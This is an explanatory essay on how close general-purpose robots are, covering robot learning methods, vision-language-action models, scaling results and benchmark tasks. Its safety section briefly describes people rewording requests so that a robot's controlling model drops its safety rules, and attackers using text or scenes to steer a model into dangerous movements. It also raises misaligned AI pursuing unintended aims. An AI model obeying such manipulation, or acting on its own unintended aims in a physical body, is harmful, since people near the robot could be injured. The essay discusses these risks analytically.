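# Is General-Purpose Robotics Close Enough to Raise Near-Term Safety Concerns?

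## What is a general-purpose robot, and what would "close" mean?

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many different physical tasks in unfamiliar places without engineers rebuilding or reprogramming it for each one. Most robots in use today do only one kind of task, such as welding a joint, vacuuming a floor or carrying goods around a warehouse. Companies in the United States and China are spending heavily on more versatile machines. Many are building humanoids, robots with a torso, two arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels. *On the Horizon* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, identifies general-purpose robots as one of three emerging technologies with transformative potential.

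It is hard to judge from public demonstrations how close such robots are. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to NDTV's *Faster Than Usain Bolt, Chinese Robot's 100-Metre Sprint Beats Humanity's Best*. The previous year's winning robot had needed more than 20 seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). Other humanoids did backflips on Chinese television in February 2026. Yet the sprinters could not brake and ran into padding behind the finish line. In the games' firefighting contest, robots had to identify hazardous materials, shut valves and use an extinguisher. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) describes one day of the contest,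 on which three of 12 teams finished. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, points out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably do a household's laundry from basket to ironing board.

This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that things people find effortless are often the hardest to automate. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) listed folding laundry and stacking blocks among the difficult tasks. Part of the reason is what the robot touches. A running track is flat and stays still, and when a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything", as Brian Machado, head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, put it in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026). A shirt, however, changes shape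 as soon as a hand lifts one corner. Most useful physical work consists of grasping, moving and changing objects, which roboticists call manipulation, so a robot's sprint record is weak evidence of how well it can do chores.

### The parts of a robot

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on the world. Robots sense with cameras, depth sensors, and gauges of force and joint position. They act through actuators, mostly electric motors, which drive the joints, wheels and grippers. The rest of the hardware is a frame, a power supply and onboard computers.

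A robot's policy is the program, usually a neural network in newer robots, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. It takes in camera images and joint readings, sends commands to the motors, and then repeats with new readings. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher formerly at DeepMind, says a walking robot may have 10 milliseconds to decide where to put its foot, which is too little time to query a distant server. He says remote computing becomes practical when the robot has roughly one second to respond. A robot can therefore control its balance and movement with an onboard computer while a larger AI model elsewhere breaks a task like "bake a cake" into steps.

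Definitions of "robot" differ. The Stanford review counts self-driving cars and drones as robots. The International Federation of Robotics, the source of many statistics on robot adoption, excludes both, according to VerWey's *Physical AI* (2026). Robot counts from different sources therefore may not cover the same machines. Some robots also do not use AI, such as early robotic vacuum cleaners and surgical robots that a surgeon steers by hand.

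Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Some companies prefer "physical AI", which VerWey treats as slightly broader but often used interchangeably with "embodied AI". Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede in *Embodied AI* that the label is partly marketing, meant to set recent work apart from traditional robotics. But it also marks a real change, most clearly in who or what decides each movement.

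### Scripted, teleoperated, narrow and general

A scripted robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on car frames thousands of times. The arm needs very little perception because the factory delivers each frame to the same position. The large majority of industrial robots in use are scripted or teleoperated.

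Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, has serious uses such as surgery, but it makes demonstrations hard to interpret. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event in October 2024, apparently with people steering them. When the company 1X launched Neo, a humanoid for the home, a person off to the side was controlling it, according to University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*. A teleoperated demonstration shows what the hardware can do, but not what the policy can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake argues that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain behind it, so what's mainly missing is good control.

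The organisers of the Beijing games distinguished between autonomous and remote-controlled robots in their rules. Robots had to be fully autonomous in every track event except the hurdles, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported. In the household contest, a single human intervention meant that the whole run counted as remote-controlled, which halved its weight in the scoring, according to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026).

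A narrow autonomous robot chooses its own movements, but only within one kind of job. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that Understanding AI's reporter visited in May 2026, a robot from the company Galbot took boxes off shelves and dropped them down a chute. It had to find and grasp each box, which a scripted arm could not have done. But the robot needed more training for every product new to the warehouse, which the company said took about five minutes. For such robots, companies tend to look for jobs that vary too much for conventional automation but are uniform enough for current AI methods to handle.

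A general-purpose robot would handle different jobs as well as different boxes. VerWey gives the example of a machine that works on a car assembly line and then sorts a bucket of hundreds of mismatched screws; in February 2026 he called such robots "aspirational". Julian describes a milder version that might already be disruptive, in which a business would "apprentice" a robot for a week to a month of data collection and then have reliable automation for that task. There is a wide range between these two, and generality is better thought of as a matter of degree.

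The measure of that degree is transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot can transfer well in one respect and poorly in another. Pete Florence, who heads the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that coping with a new background was basically a solved problem for his company. He was less sure about new objects, and gave the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then meets one with buckles. A video of the robot packing the first backpack doesn't show whether it could pack the second, which is why Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume no transfer unless a demonstration explicitly tests it. That seems the right default, and it means that much promotional footage is not evidence of generality.

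Hopes of broader transfer rest on robot foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many robot tasks. Until a few years ago, Julian says, automating a new task meant hiring a roomful of specialists to write software for it. With a foundation model, developers would instead collect some examples of the task and train the existing model further. One common type, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023. Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, told Quanta Magazine that a robot with such a model can infer from "I'm thirsty" that it should find a drink and pick it up, whereas programmers once had to code each step.

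### Why generality does not require a human shape

The case for humanoids is that people have built homes and workplaces around the human body. Stairs, door handles and shelves suit a machine with legs, hands and human proportions. Julian adds the manufacturers' argument that a general-purpose "brain" is of limited use without a general-purpose body.

But many jobs do not need a humanoid body. According to the Stanford review, other kinds of robot are more effective at handling materials and doing repetitive assembly than humanoids, which cost more and are more complex. VerWey puts the price of a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000 and that of an industrial arm at $20,000 to $150,000. Wheels are cheaper than legs and keep a robot upright when the power fails, but they are less suited to stairs and rough ground. Even at the humanoid games, TianYi 2.0, which its maker entered in every practical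 contest, had a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down to reach different heights.

Rivière and Denain therefore ignored shape in their assessment and rated whichever robot did each task best. A pair of arms on a wheeled base that could cook, clean and fold laundry in any flat would be a general-purpose robot, while a humanoid that can only follow one rehearsed path across a stage is a narrow one. Shape still affects how hard a skill is to learn. Fung notes that a fixed arm can reach across a table without risk of falling, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to make the same reach, so a skill learned on one body does not transfer directly to another.

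### What people mean by "close"

Calling general-purpose robots "close" can mean that the capability exists in a laboratory, that many people will soon live or work with such robots, or that robots will soon be able to cause serious harm. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Rivière and Denain grade robotic capability on a five-step scale that starts with fragments of a task, passes through laboratory validation and pilot projects, and ends with commercial deployment that has proved its value. The company Physical Intelligence made a real advance when it taught robots to peel an orange and turn a sock inside out. But the robots succeeded about half the time across the company's set of such tasks, which was not reliable enough to sell them as household appliances.

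Sales figures are also misleading. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that most people who buy humanoids want them for research or marketing, since the machines can do little useful work. Rising shipments show that factories can build humanoids, but they are weaker evidence that the humanoids work well.

Amazon's Vulcan is useful but not general-purpose. This warehouse arm picks and stows many kinds of items, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it cannot handle something. Rivière and Denain place it in the top category of their scale. But the arm stays in one place, can move only in very limited ways and does one kind of work. Installing thousands more would not bring Amazon closer to a household robot. It would not add much danger either, since Vulcan works in a zone that people do not enter.

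By contrast, a humanoid needs no intelligence, dexterity or even a working policy to injure someone by falling. It only has to be heavy and too close to a person. Most legged humanoids stay upright only because their motors constantly correct their balance, so they fall if the motors stop. Agility Robotics found that a circuit board in the leg of some of its Digit humanoids was slowly flexing with use. Eventually a crouch would disconnect a cable, the leg would fail and the robot would fall over. Agility keeps its deployed robots in enclosures away from workers, and 1X has excluded families with young children from its planned home trials.

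Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that Rodney Brooks, a former MIT laboratory director and co-creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks general-purpose humanoids will not come into homes soon and are not safe enough to be around people. These views are compatible because a robot can be unsafe without being general-purpose. But capability and danger are still connected in practice. A robot that can cook will spend its time near knives, hot oil and children, and a fault that is rare in one machine will happen regularly across a million.

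### Accidents, misuse and harmful action by the AI

An accident is harm that neither a person nor the robot's software intended, for example when a cable works loose or a policy misjudges a scene. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a robot for a harmful purpose, for instance by wording a request so that the AI model in control drops its safety rules. Harmful action by the AI itself would come from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

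Perlo and colleagues count misaligned behaviour among the causes of accidental harm, alongside hardware faults. It is better treated separately, because the maintenance that prevents hardware faults won't correct a model with the wrong aims. The concerns also depend on progress in different ways. Accidents were possible with the robots of forty years ago and still are. Misuse becomes more serious as robots get better at following unfamiliar instructions, because a robot that cannot reliably open a door is little help to someone planning harm. Misaligned action would require an AI system that can plan towards its own ends and a body that can carry out the plan, so it depends most on capabilities that are still in dispute.

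Engineers have worked on robot safety for decades. Their simplest measures are fences, and sensors that stop an arm when someone comes near. Their mathematical tools include control barrier functions, which limit a robot's commands so that it stays in states defined as safe, and temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "never move while the gate is open". Such methods work well when someone can state the danger beforehand as a distance, a speed or a force.

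A model that accepts open-ended instructions makes this harder. An inspector can check every movement a scripted arm will make, but nobody can list everything a household might ask of a robot. The danger also often depends on what the objects are. Putting a towel on a shelf and putting it on a lit stove may involve almost the same motion, speed and force, so a limit on speed or force would not prevent one and allow the other. Avoiding this kind of danger is called semantic safety, and it requires some understanding of towels and stoves. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a written instruction, or a scene in front of the cameras, to make a VLA perform dangerous movements that defences built for text or images alone would miss. They consider existing robot regulations ill-suited to machines with this much autonomy, particularly those that keep learning after an inspector has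 approved them.

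## How do robots learn to act?

For decades, engineers split robot control among separate programs. A perception module estimated what was in front of the robot and where, a planning module worked out a path for the arm, and a control module turned the path into motor commands. Researchers specialised along similar lines. Generalist (2026), some of whose staff helped to invent vision-language-action models (VLAs), recalls a common view that a roboticist had to choose between perception and control.

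Modules pass each other short summaries. Six numbers are enough to plan a grasp on a box, three for its position and three for its orientation, but a crumpled shirt has no comparably short description. Errors in one module also affect the modules after it. If the perception module estimates that a cup is two centimetres to the left of its true position, even a planner that works correctly will produce a path to the wrong spot. In an account published by Physical Intelligence, a partner company that packs online orders blames soft packaging and the variety of items for a "long tail" of problems that conventional automation was too rigid to handle.

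A learned policy replaces most of this chain with one neural network, which is trained as a whole. Some of the old design remains at the lowest level. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that sends commands to a simple conventional controller, which drives each joint towards the requested position. But the network produces no list of objects and positions that an engineer could check after a failure. Understanding AI lists debugging neural networks among the new difficulties that these methods bring to deployment.

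### Copying demonstrations

Developers train most general robot policies by imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. An operator remotely controls the robot through a task many times. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI. A computer records the camera images and joint sensor readings at each moment, and the command sent to the robot. At 50 commands a second, a common rate for Physical Intelligence's robots, one minute of work yields 3,000 pairs of observation and action. People then add written labels, such as "clean the kitchen" for a whole recording and "open the fridge door" for one part of it.

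During training, the network receives an observation and an instruction and assigns probabilities to the possible actions. The training program then adjusts the network to make the operator's action more probable. In simplified notation, the aim is to maximise the average of log π(a | o, C) over all the recordings, where π is the policy, a is the short run of actions that the operator carried out, o is the recent observations, and C is the instruction and any other context. Suppose the network gives the operator's action a probability of 0.1, whose natural logarithm is −2.3. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the logarithm rises to −0.7, so the training program keeps the adjustment.

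No term in this formula depends on whether the sock ended up inside out. The policy learns what operators did, including habits unrelated to the instruction. If every recording of a scene shows the same behaviour, a network can match the recordings well while ignoring the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested for this by asking robots to reverse a familiar routine, putting rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin. Their model did much better than earlier ones, which tended to follow the usual routine.

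A more basic problem is that small errors accumulate. A policy that has learned to place a cup in a rack may let the arm drift a centimetre off course. The cameras then show a view that was not in any demonstration, so the next command is likely to be worse and to lead to an even less familiar view. In a hypothetical case, a policy that issues 50 commands a second, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of an error it cannot recover from, has a 39% chance of failing within ten seconds and a 63% chance within twenty.

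Perfect demonstrations do not solve this, because they never show how to correct a mistake. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained a model in two stages, first on a large, uneven collection of recordings that included corrections and recoveries, then on a smaller set of clean demonstrations. The robot is meant to try to act as in the clean demonstrations but draw on the earlier recordings when something goes wrong.

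Ai and colleagues also trained on failures, including earlier models' unsuccessful attempts. Simply adding such data would teach a robot to fail, so the researchers labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from one to five, and the places where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is in use, its software specifies a fast performance with a quality score of five and no mistakes. Robots did worse on every task in the comparison when the researchers left out either the labels or the earlier models' attempts. The largest difference was in the number of successes per hour.

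### How a vision-language-action model produces movement

Demonstrations cover only a small share of the things in an ordinary house. A VLA fills some of the gap by starting from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet. For π0, Physical Intelligence's first general policy, Black and colleagues started with PaliGemma, an open model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and added 300 million parameters for movement. They then trained the combined model on about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks and seven robot configurations, and on an open dataset from 22 types of robot. Ai and colleagues used the request "pick up an object I would use to eat soup" as a test. The internet training helps with requests like this one, even if no demonstration described a spoon that way.

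Such a model can produce movements the same way it produces text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers can divide the range of each joint into numbered steps and have the model output those numbers as tokens. Earlier VLAs did this, but producing tokens one after another is slow, and Black and colleagues found that quick, dexterous tasks were a major challenge for such models. More compact encodings help. In January 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced one called FAST, which let it train general policies five times as fast as before.

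The other way is to attach a smaller network, called an action expert, that generates a short run of movements all at once. π0 does this by flow matching. In training, the program blends a demonstrated run of movements, A, with random noise, ε, to get τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ goes from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the demonstration. Given the blend, the images and the instruction, the network learns to predict the direction towards the demonstration. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in ten small steps, ending with a run of 50 commands. Diffusion, which many image generators use, is a closely related method that also turns noise into a finished output in steps.

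The network starts from random noise because people do the same task differently. Suppose half the operators reached round a bottle on the left and half on the right. A network that predicted the average of their movements would drive the hand into the bottle, whereas one that starts from noise can produce either route.

The company's latest named model is π0.7, released in April 2026. In October 2026 the company began offering its models to other businesses through an online service, and the announcement, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), named no successor. π0.7 has about five billion parameters and uses both methods. Its main part, adapted from Google's Gemma 3, learns to predict action tokens during training, while an action expert with 860 million parameters generates the robot's movements by flow matching. The action expert reads from the main part, but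 its training errors do not alter the main part, which makes the main part's training more stable.

On most of the robots that Ai and colleagues used, a run of 50 commands lasts one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new run generated from more recent images. The arm keeps moving while the network computes, so the researchers trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Longer or irregular delays can be a problem when the model runs on a distant server. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that Sunday Robotics moved its software onto the robot after unsteady home Wi-Fi harmed performance.

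Some developers question whether a robot model should begin with internet text and images. Generalist trained about 99% of the parameters of its GEN-1 model from scratch and calls vision-language training a "crutch" for developers with too little physical data. That view is plausible for a company with half a million hours of recordings, but less helpful to one with a few thousand hours, for which the internet is still the easiest source of knowledge about everyday objects.

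It is also hard to tell how far a VLA generalizes beyond its training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it step by step, although the company had collected no demonstrations of that task. When its staff searched the training data, they found two recordings of robots closing air fryers and some open-source footage. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the open-source footage shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. π0.7 showed transfer more clearly when it folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. Its training data included much smaller arms folding laundry, but no folding by the industrial pair, whose size and position called for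 different movements.

### Why walking is easier to learn than handling objects

Walking and dancing robots mostly learn differently, by reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy controls a virtual robot, and training scores the results and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. For walking, the score might reward movement at the requested speed and deduct points for falls and wasted energy. For a dance, it might reward closeness to a recorded human performance. No operator has to demonstrate each motor command. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, faster than real time and without damaging hardware when they fall.

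A simulation is never quite accurate, so developers vary it on purpose. They change the friction of the ground, the weight of the robot and the strength of its motors from one attempt to the next. A policy that copes with all the variations has a good chance of working in reality. Developers can also vary the robot's body. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, split almost equally among humanoid, four-legged and six-legged robots. Without further training, the policy then controlled real robots, including some whose joints the researchers had restricted.

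Training in simulation works for walking because the floor doesn't move and walking depends mostly on the robot's own body, which its manufacturer has measured. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot can often recover with its next step. Walking is also easy to score, since the simulator always has the robot's exact speed and height.

Manipulation is different because the robot has to predict how another object will behave. Understanding AI gives the examples of a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water, which all respond differently when someone picks them up. Whether a glass slips may depend on the friction across a few millimetres of fingertip, and a simulator that gets the friction wrong can reward a grip that fails in reality. The score is also harder to write, because defining "neatly folded" for every garment is more difficult than measuring forward speed. Simulation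 is still useful for rigid objects with known shapes, such as pegs and blocks.

One robot can combine the two kinds of learning. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), researchers at NVIDIA and two American universities, used a VLA to control the arms and hands of a Unitree G1 humanoid while it put plates in a rack. A separately trained policy controlled its legs and kept it balanced. Manipulation is the more valuable of the two skills. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that solving it would unlock more than 90% of the value of robotics.

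### Learning the physics from video

A neural network might learn from video how a shirt behaves, even if engineers can't write accurate equations for it. This is the idea behind world models, which predict how a scene will change, often as images or video. Some developers use them to make artificial training data. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* describes GWM Robotics, which the video company Runway built to produce such data for training and testing robots. A robot could also use a world model to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Generalist says world models became fashionable in early 2026, as VLAs had been from 2023 to 2025. Its own work combines ideas from both.

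π0.7 uses a world model for a more limited purpose. A language component first picks the next step, such as opening the fridge. The world model, which Ai and colleagues adapted from an image generator, then draws what the robot's cameras should show when that step is complete. The VLA works out the movements that lead from the present view to the picture. A picture can show where the gripper should hold the handle, which the words "open the fridge door" leave out. The robot requests new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.

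Generated pictures contain errors, so the researchers trained the policy on many of them as well as on real images of later moments. They included goal pictures in only a quarter of the training examples so that the policy would also learn to work without them. The world model supplies only the goal, while the policy that controls the motors has learned from real movements. This division of labour seems sensible because a video can look convincing even when the forces it implies are wrong.

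Video of people is another way to address the shortage of robot data. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *EgoDex* that manipulation has no equivalent of the internet's vast store of text. The Apple team used the company's Vision Pro headsets to record 829 hours of people doing 194 kinds of tabletop task and to track the joints of each hand. Ordinary first-person video is far more plentiful, but it contains no joint readings or motor commands.

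Zheng and colleagues estimated the missing movements with software that tracked the wearer's head and 21 points on each hand. The software then converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robotic hand with 22 independent movements. After training on 20,854 hours of such video, the model still had to learn how a robot's cameras and joints corresponded to the wearer's. For this, the researchers used about 50 hours of recordings of people and only four hours of robots doing similar tasks at matching tables. Finally, they fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. When they trained only on wrist movement, robots often held tools too weakly or closed their hands too early.

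Generalist records people with wearable devices instead. The company says its GEN-1 model used no robot data in its main training and needed about an hour of it to adapt to each task. It also argues that wearables capture faster and more fluid movement than teleoperation, because remote operators work with delays, a limited view and no sense of touch.

### Practice on real robots

A policy that only imitates will usually not get much better than the people it copies. Reinforcement learning on real robots can improve the policy further and avoids the inaccurate physics of simulation. But it is slow, because each attempt takes as long as the task itself and a person may have to reset the task afterwards, for example by crumpling a shirt the robot has just folded. Repeated practice also wears out equipment.

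In November 2025 Physical Intelligence used this method, which it called Recap, to make robots faster and more reliable at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, with a specialised model for each task. Ai and colleagues later added recordings of those models at work to the training data of π0.7, a general model, with labels for speed and quality. π0.7 then matched the specialised models on all these tasks, and folded more laundry and assembled more boxes per hour than they did. A general model can therefore improve from practice on one task without a person demonstrating the better technique.

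GEN-1 also learned partly from its own experience, and it became faster than its demonstrators. It sometimes did things that were not in its training for a task, such as shaking a bag to settle an object inside it or reaching for something that was falling. Generalist considers this improvisation useful but also a possible liability, because the actions have physical consequences and a user may not want them. A company can't prevent unwanted improvisation just by checking that its demonstrations contain nothing dangerous.

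### Does performance rise predictably with data?

Language models improved steadily in part because developers could forecast the benefit of making them larger. Researchers found that prediction error falls smoothly as data, computing power and model size increase, a pattern called a scaling law. According to *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), some of these trends hold over a range of more than ten million-fold. If robotics has similar laws, companies can estimate how much data a given improvement will require.

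The largest test comes from Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, which describes models trained on up to 270,000 hours of real manipulation. Generalist trained versions on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far their predicted next actions were from the recorded ones. More data reduced the error on all 16. The error L followed the curve L(D) = (Dc/D)^α, where D is the amount of data and Dc and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.1, every doubling of the data would cut the error by about 7%.

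To test whether lower prediction error made robots work better, Generalist ran blind comparisons on real robots. Those whose models were trained on more data succeeded more often. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from additional data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with video of people. They compared five amounts of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and each doubling lowered the prediction error by about the same amount. The robots' average score on real tasks, such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottles, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off. The score gives partial credit (grasping the tongs earns 0.4 on a task that involves moving fruit with them), so 0.71 does not mean that 71% of attempts succeeded.

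These results are good evidence that data helps, and two groups obtained them with different data and models. They are weaker evidence about what a hundred times more data would do. The video experiment covers only a factor of 20, and its straight line must eventually bend, because it would otherwise predict an impossible error below zero. Generalist has since increased its training data to half a million hours for GEN-1. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the prediction error of its August 2026 model was still falling after eight months of training. But the company changed its algorithms during this period, so data alone may not explain the progress.

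Hours are also a crude measure of a robot dataset, because much of the data is effectively repeated. Successive moments in a recording look much alike, and so do a hundred recordings made at the same table. *Teach and Grow* (2026) summarises large imitation-learning experiments in which adding new objects and surroundings often helped more than adding demonstrations under the same conditions. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume. A company may therefore learn less from filming one warehouse for a year than from filming a thousand homes for a few hours each.

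Robots need far more data to learn precise tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports simulated experiments on inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. As expected, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. When the permitted error, P, was varied, the number of demonstrations needed, N, followed log N = m/(P − c) + n, where c is the smallest error the whole system can achieve, and m and n are constants. N rises ever more steeply as P approaches c. If the term m/(P − c) multiplies N by ten at one tolerance, halving the gap between P and c makes it multiply N by a hundred. At some point it becomes more practical to buy a better gripper or camera, which could lower c, than to collect more data.

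Developers still gather new data for most jobs. Physical Intelligence describes the same cycle across its partners, whose machines range from kitchen arms to a wheel loader on a construction site. Developers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. One partner, Almond, needed four days of this cycle before its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of parts used to build that same robot. In October 2026 the company Dream Labs offered a model that needs no such adaptation, but Understanding Robots reports that this works only for robots with two arms and a fixed base.

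## What can robots do reliably today?

Robots already work reliably at a few jobs in places that suit them. They can attempt many more, but when companies tested robots on unfamiliar tasks or in unfamiliar homes in 2026, average success rates ranged from about a third to two-thirds.

A robot's reliability is how often it finishes a task without help. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* observes that it is much easier to build a robot that can do a task once than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time and does its task 200 times a day will fail about twice a day. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, where someone can pick up a dropped box, but it would be alarming in a kitchen if the robot were carrying hot oil.

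### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks in industry, the home and navigation. For each task, they considered the best robot's reliability, its speed compared with a person's, its cost, the conditions it needed, and whether it could handle new places and objects. Much of their evidence came from companies' own demonstrations.

| Grade | What a robot must have shown | Tasks |
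|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value, at the safety and quality the field requires | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
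| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |

All three navigation tasks received one of the top two grades, but only one of the 11 manipulation tasks did. Navigation requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off its path when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Hydrus, an underwater robot that costs about $45,000, can inspect pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, work that would otherwise need divers or a remotely operated vehicle. Wheeled delivery robots are also reliable, though they sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road.

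Warehouse picking does involve grasping, but the operator can arrange the building around the robot. Besides Amazon's Vulcan, Rivière and Denain give the example of Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. An employee first has to bring Stretch to the right container. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%.

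Uniform objects also make manipulation easier. Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough for the clients. Household laundry is more varied. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts but 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans, which is one reason laundry folding did not get a higher grade.

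Cooking and furniture assembly involve many steps and many kinds of object. The closest thing to a furniture-assembling robot was one at UC Berkeley that held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. Cooking robots could grill meat or make a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete pasta dish or salad. Delays also matter more in cooking than in handling laundry, because food burns if the robot takes too long to find the spatula.

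Speed was a smaller obstacle than reliability or transfer. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household may not mind if it folds laundry slowly while everyone is out.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

When Rivière and Denain wrote, the humanoid maker Figure had not shown that its robots could do household tasks in new places. In September 2026 the company tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had collected no training data. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version of the model that had not trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour did so in 9%.

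Figure released about four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp the last object on a floor, then changed its angle and tried again. Another robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

This is much stronger evidence of transfer than existed in February, but it does not raise laundry or tidying to the pilot grade. Rivière and Denain estimated that a large consumer market would open up if robots could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. A robot that leaves 44% of its tasks unfinished needs someone to check on it, which removes much of the reason for buying one. The completion rate also doesn't show how the failed attempts ended, since a half-folded towel and a knocked-over lamp each count as one failure.

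### The Humanoid Olympics

Companies usually choose which tasks their robots demonstrate. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson instead published his own list of 15 household tasks, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, and offered medals to the first robots to do them. He required an uncut video at normal speed of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

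Holson chose tasks he thought would need new techniques. Robots trained by demonstration could already fold towels, but they had almost no sense of touch, could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing a hand, and were accurate only to about one to three centimetres. He expected it to be three to ten years before a robot could hang a dress shirt. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says he had expected robots to manage the other difficult tasks in a year or a year and a half.

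Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of the 15.

| Event | Tasks Physical Intelligence completed | Tasks it did not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing pull door | Round-knob push door; self-closing push door |
| Laundry | Folding an inside-out T-shirt; turning a sock inside out | Hanging a dress shirt |
| Tools | Cleaning a window; making a peanut butter sandwich; using a key | None |
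| Fingertips | Using a dog-waste bag | Rolling matched socks; peeling an orange by hand |
| Wet tasks | Wiping a counter; washing peanut butter off its gripper; washing a greasy pan | None |

Some accounts, including Scientific American's, count 11 because the robot also peeled an orange. The company did not count the orange because the robot broke the rules by using a tool. Other teams had already completed two of the easier tasks. IHMC Robotics' robot went through the round-knob door in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics' robot rolled the socks.

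*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task on average. Understanding AI found that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. The company fine-tuned its general model for the tasks, using less than nine hours of data for most of them, such as 176 demonstrations for the sock task. When it started instead from a vision-language model with no robot training, the robots never succeeded and got 9% of the way through a task on average.

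That comparison shows that a few hours of demonstrations were enough only because the model already had general experience of handling objects. Holson was also surprised that cameras were sufficient for tasks he thought would require force sensors. For example, when spreading peanut butter, the robot could judge how hard it was pressing by watching the knife bend and the bread squash.

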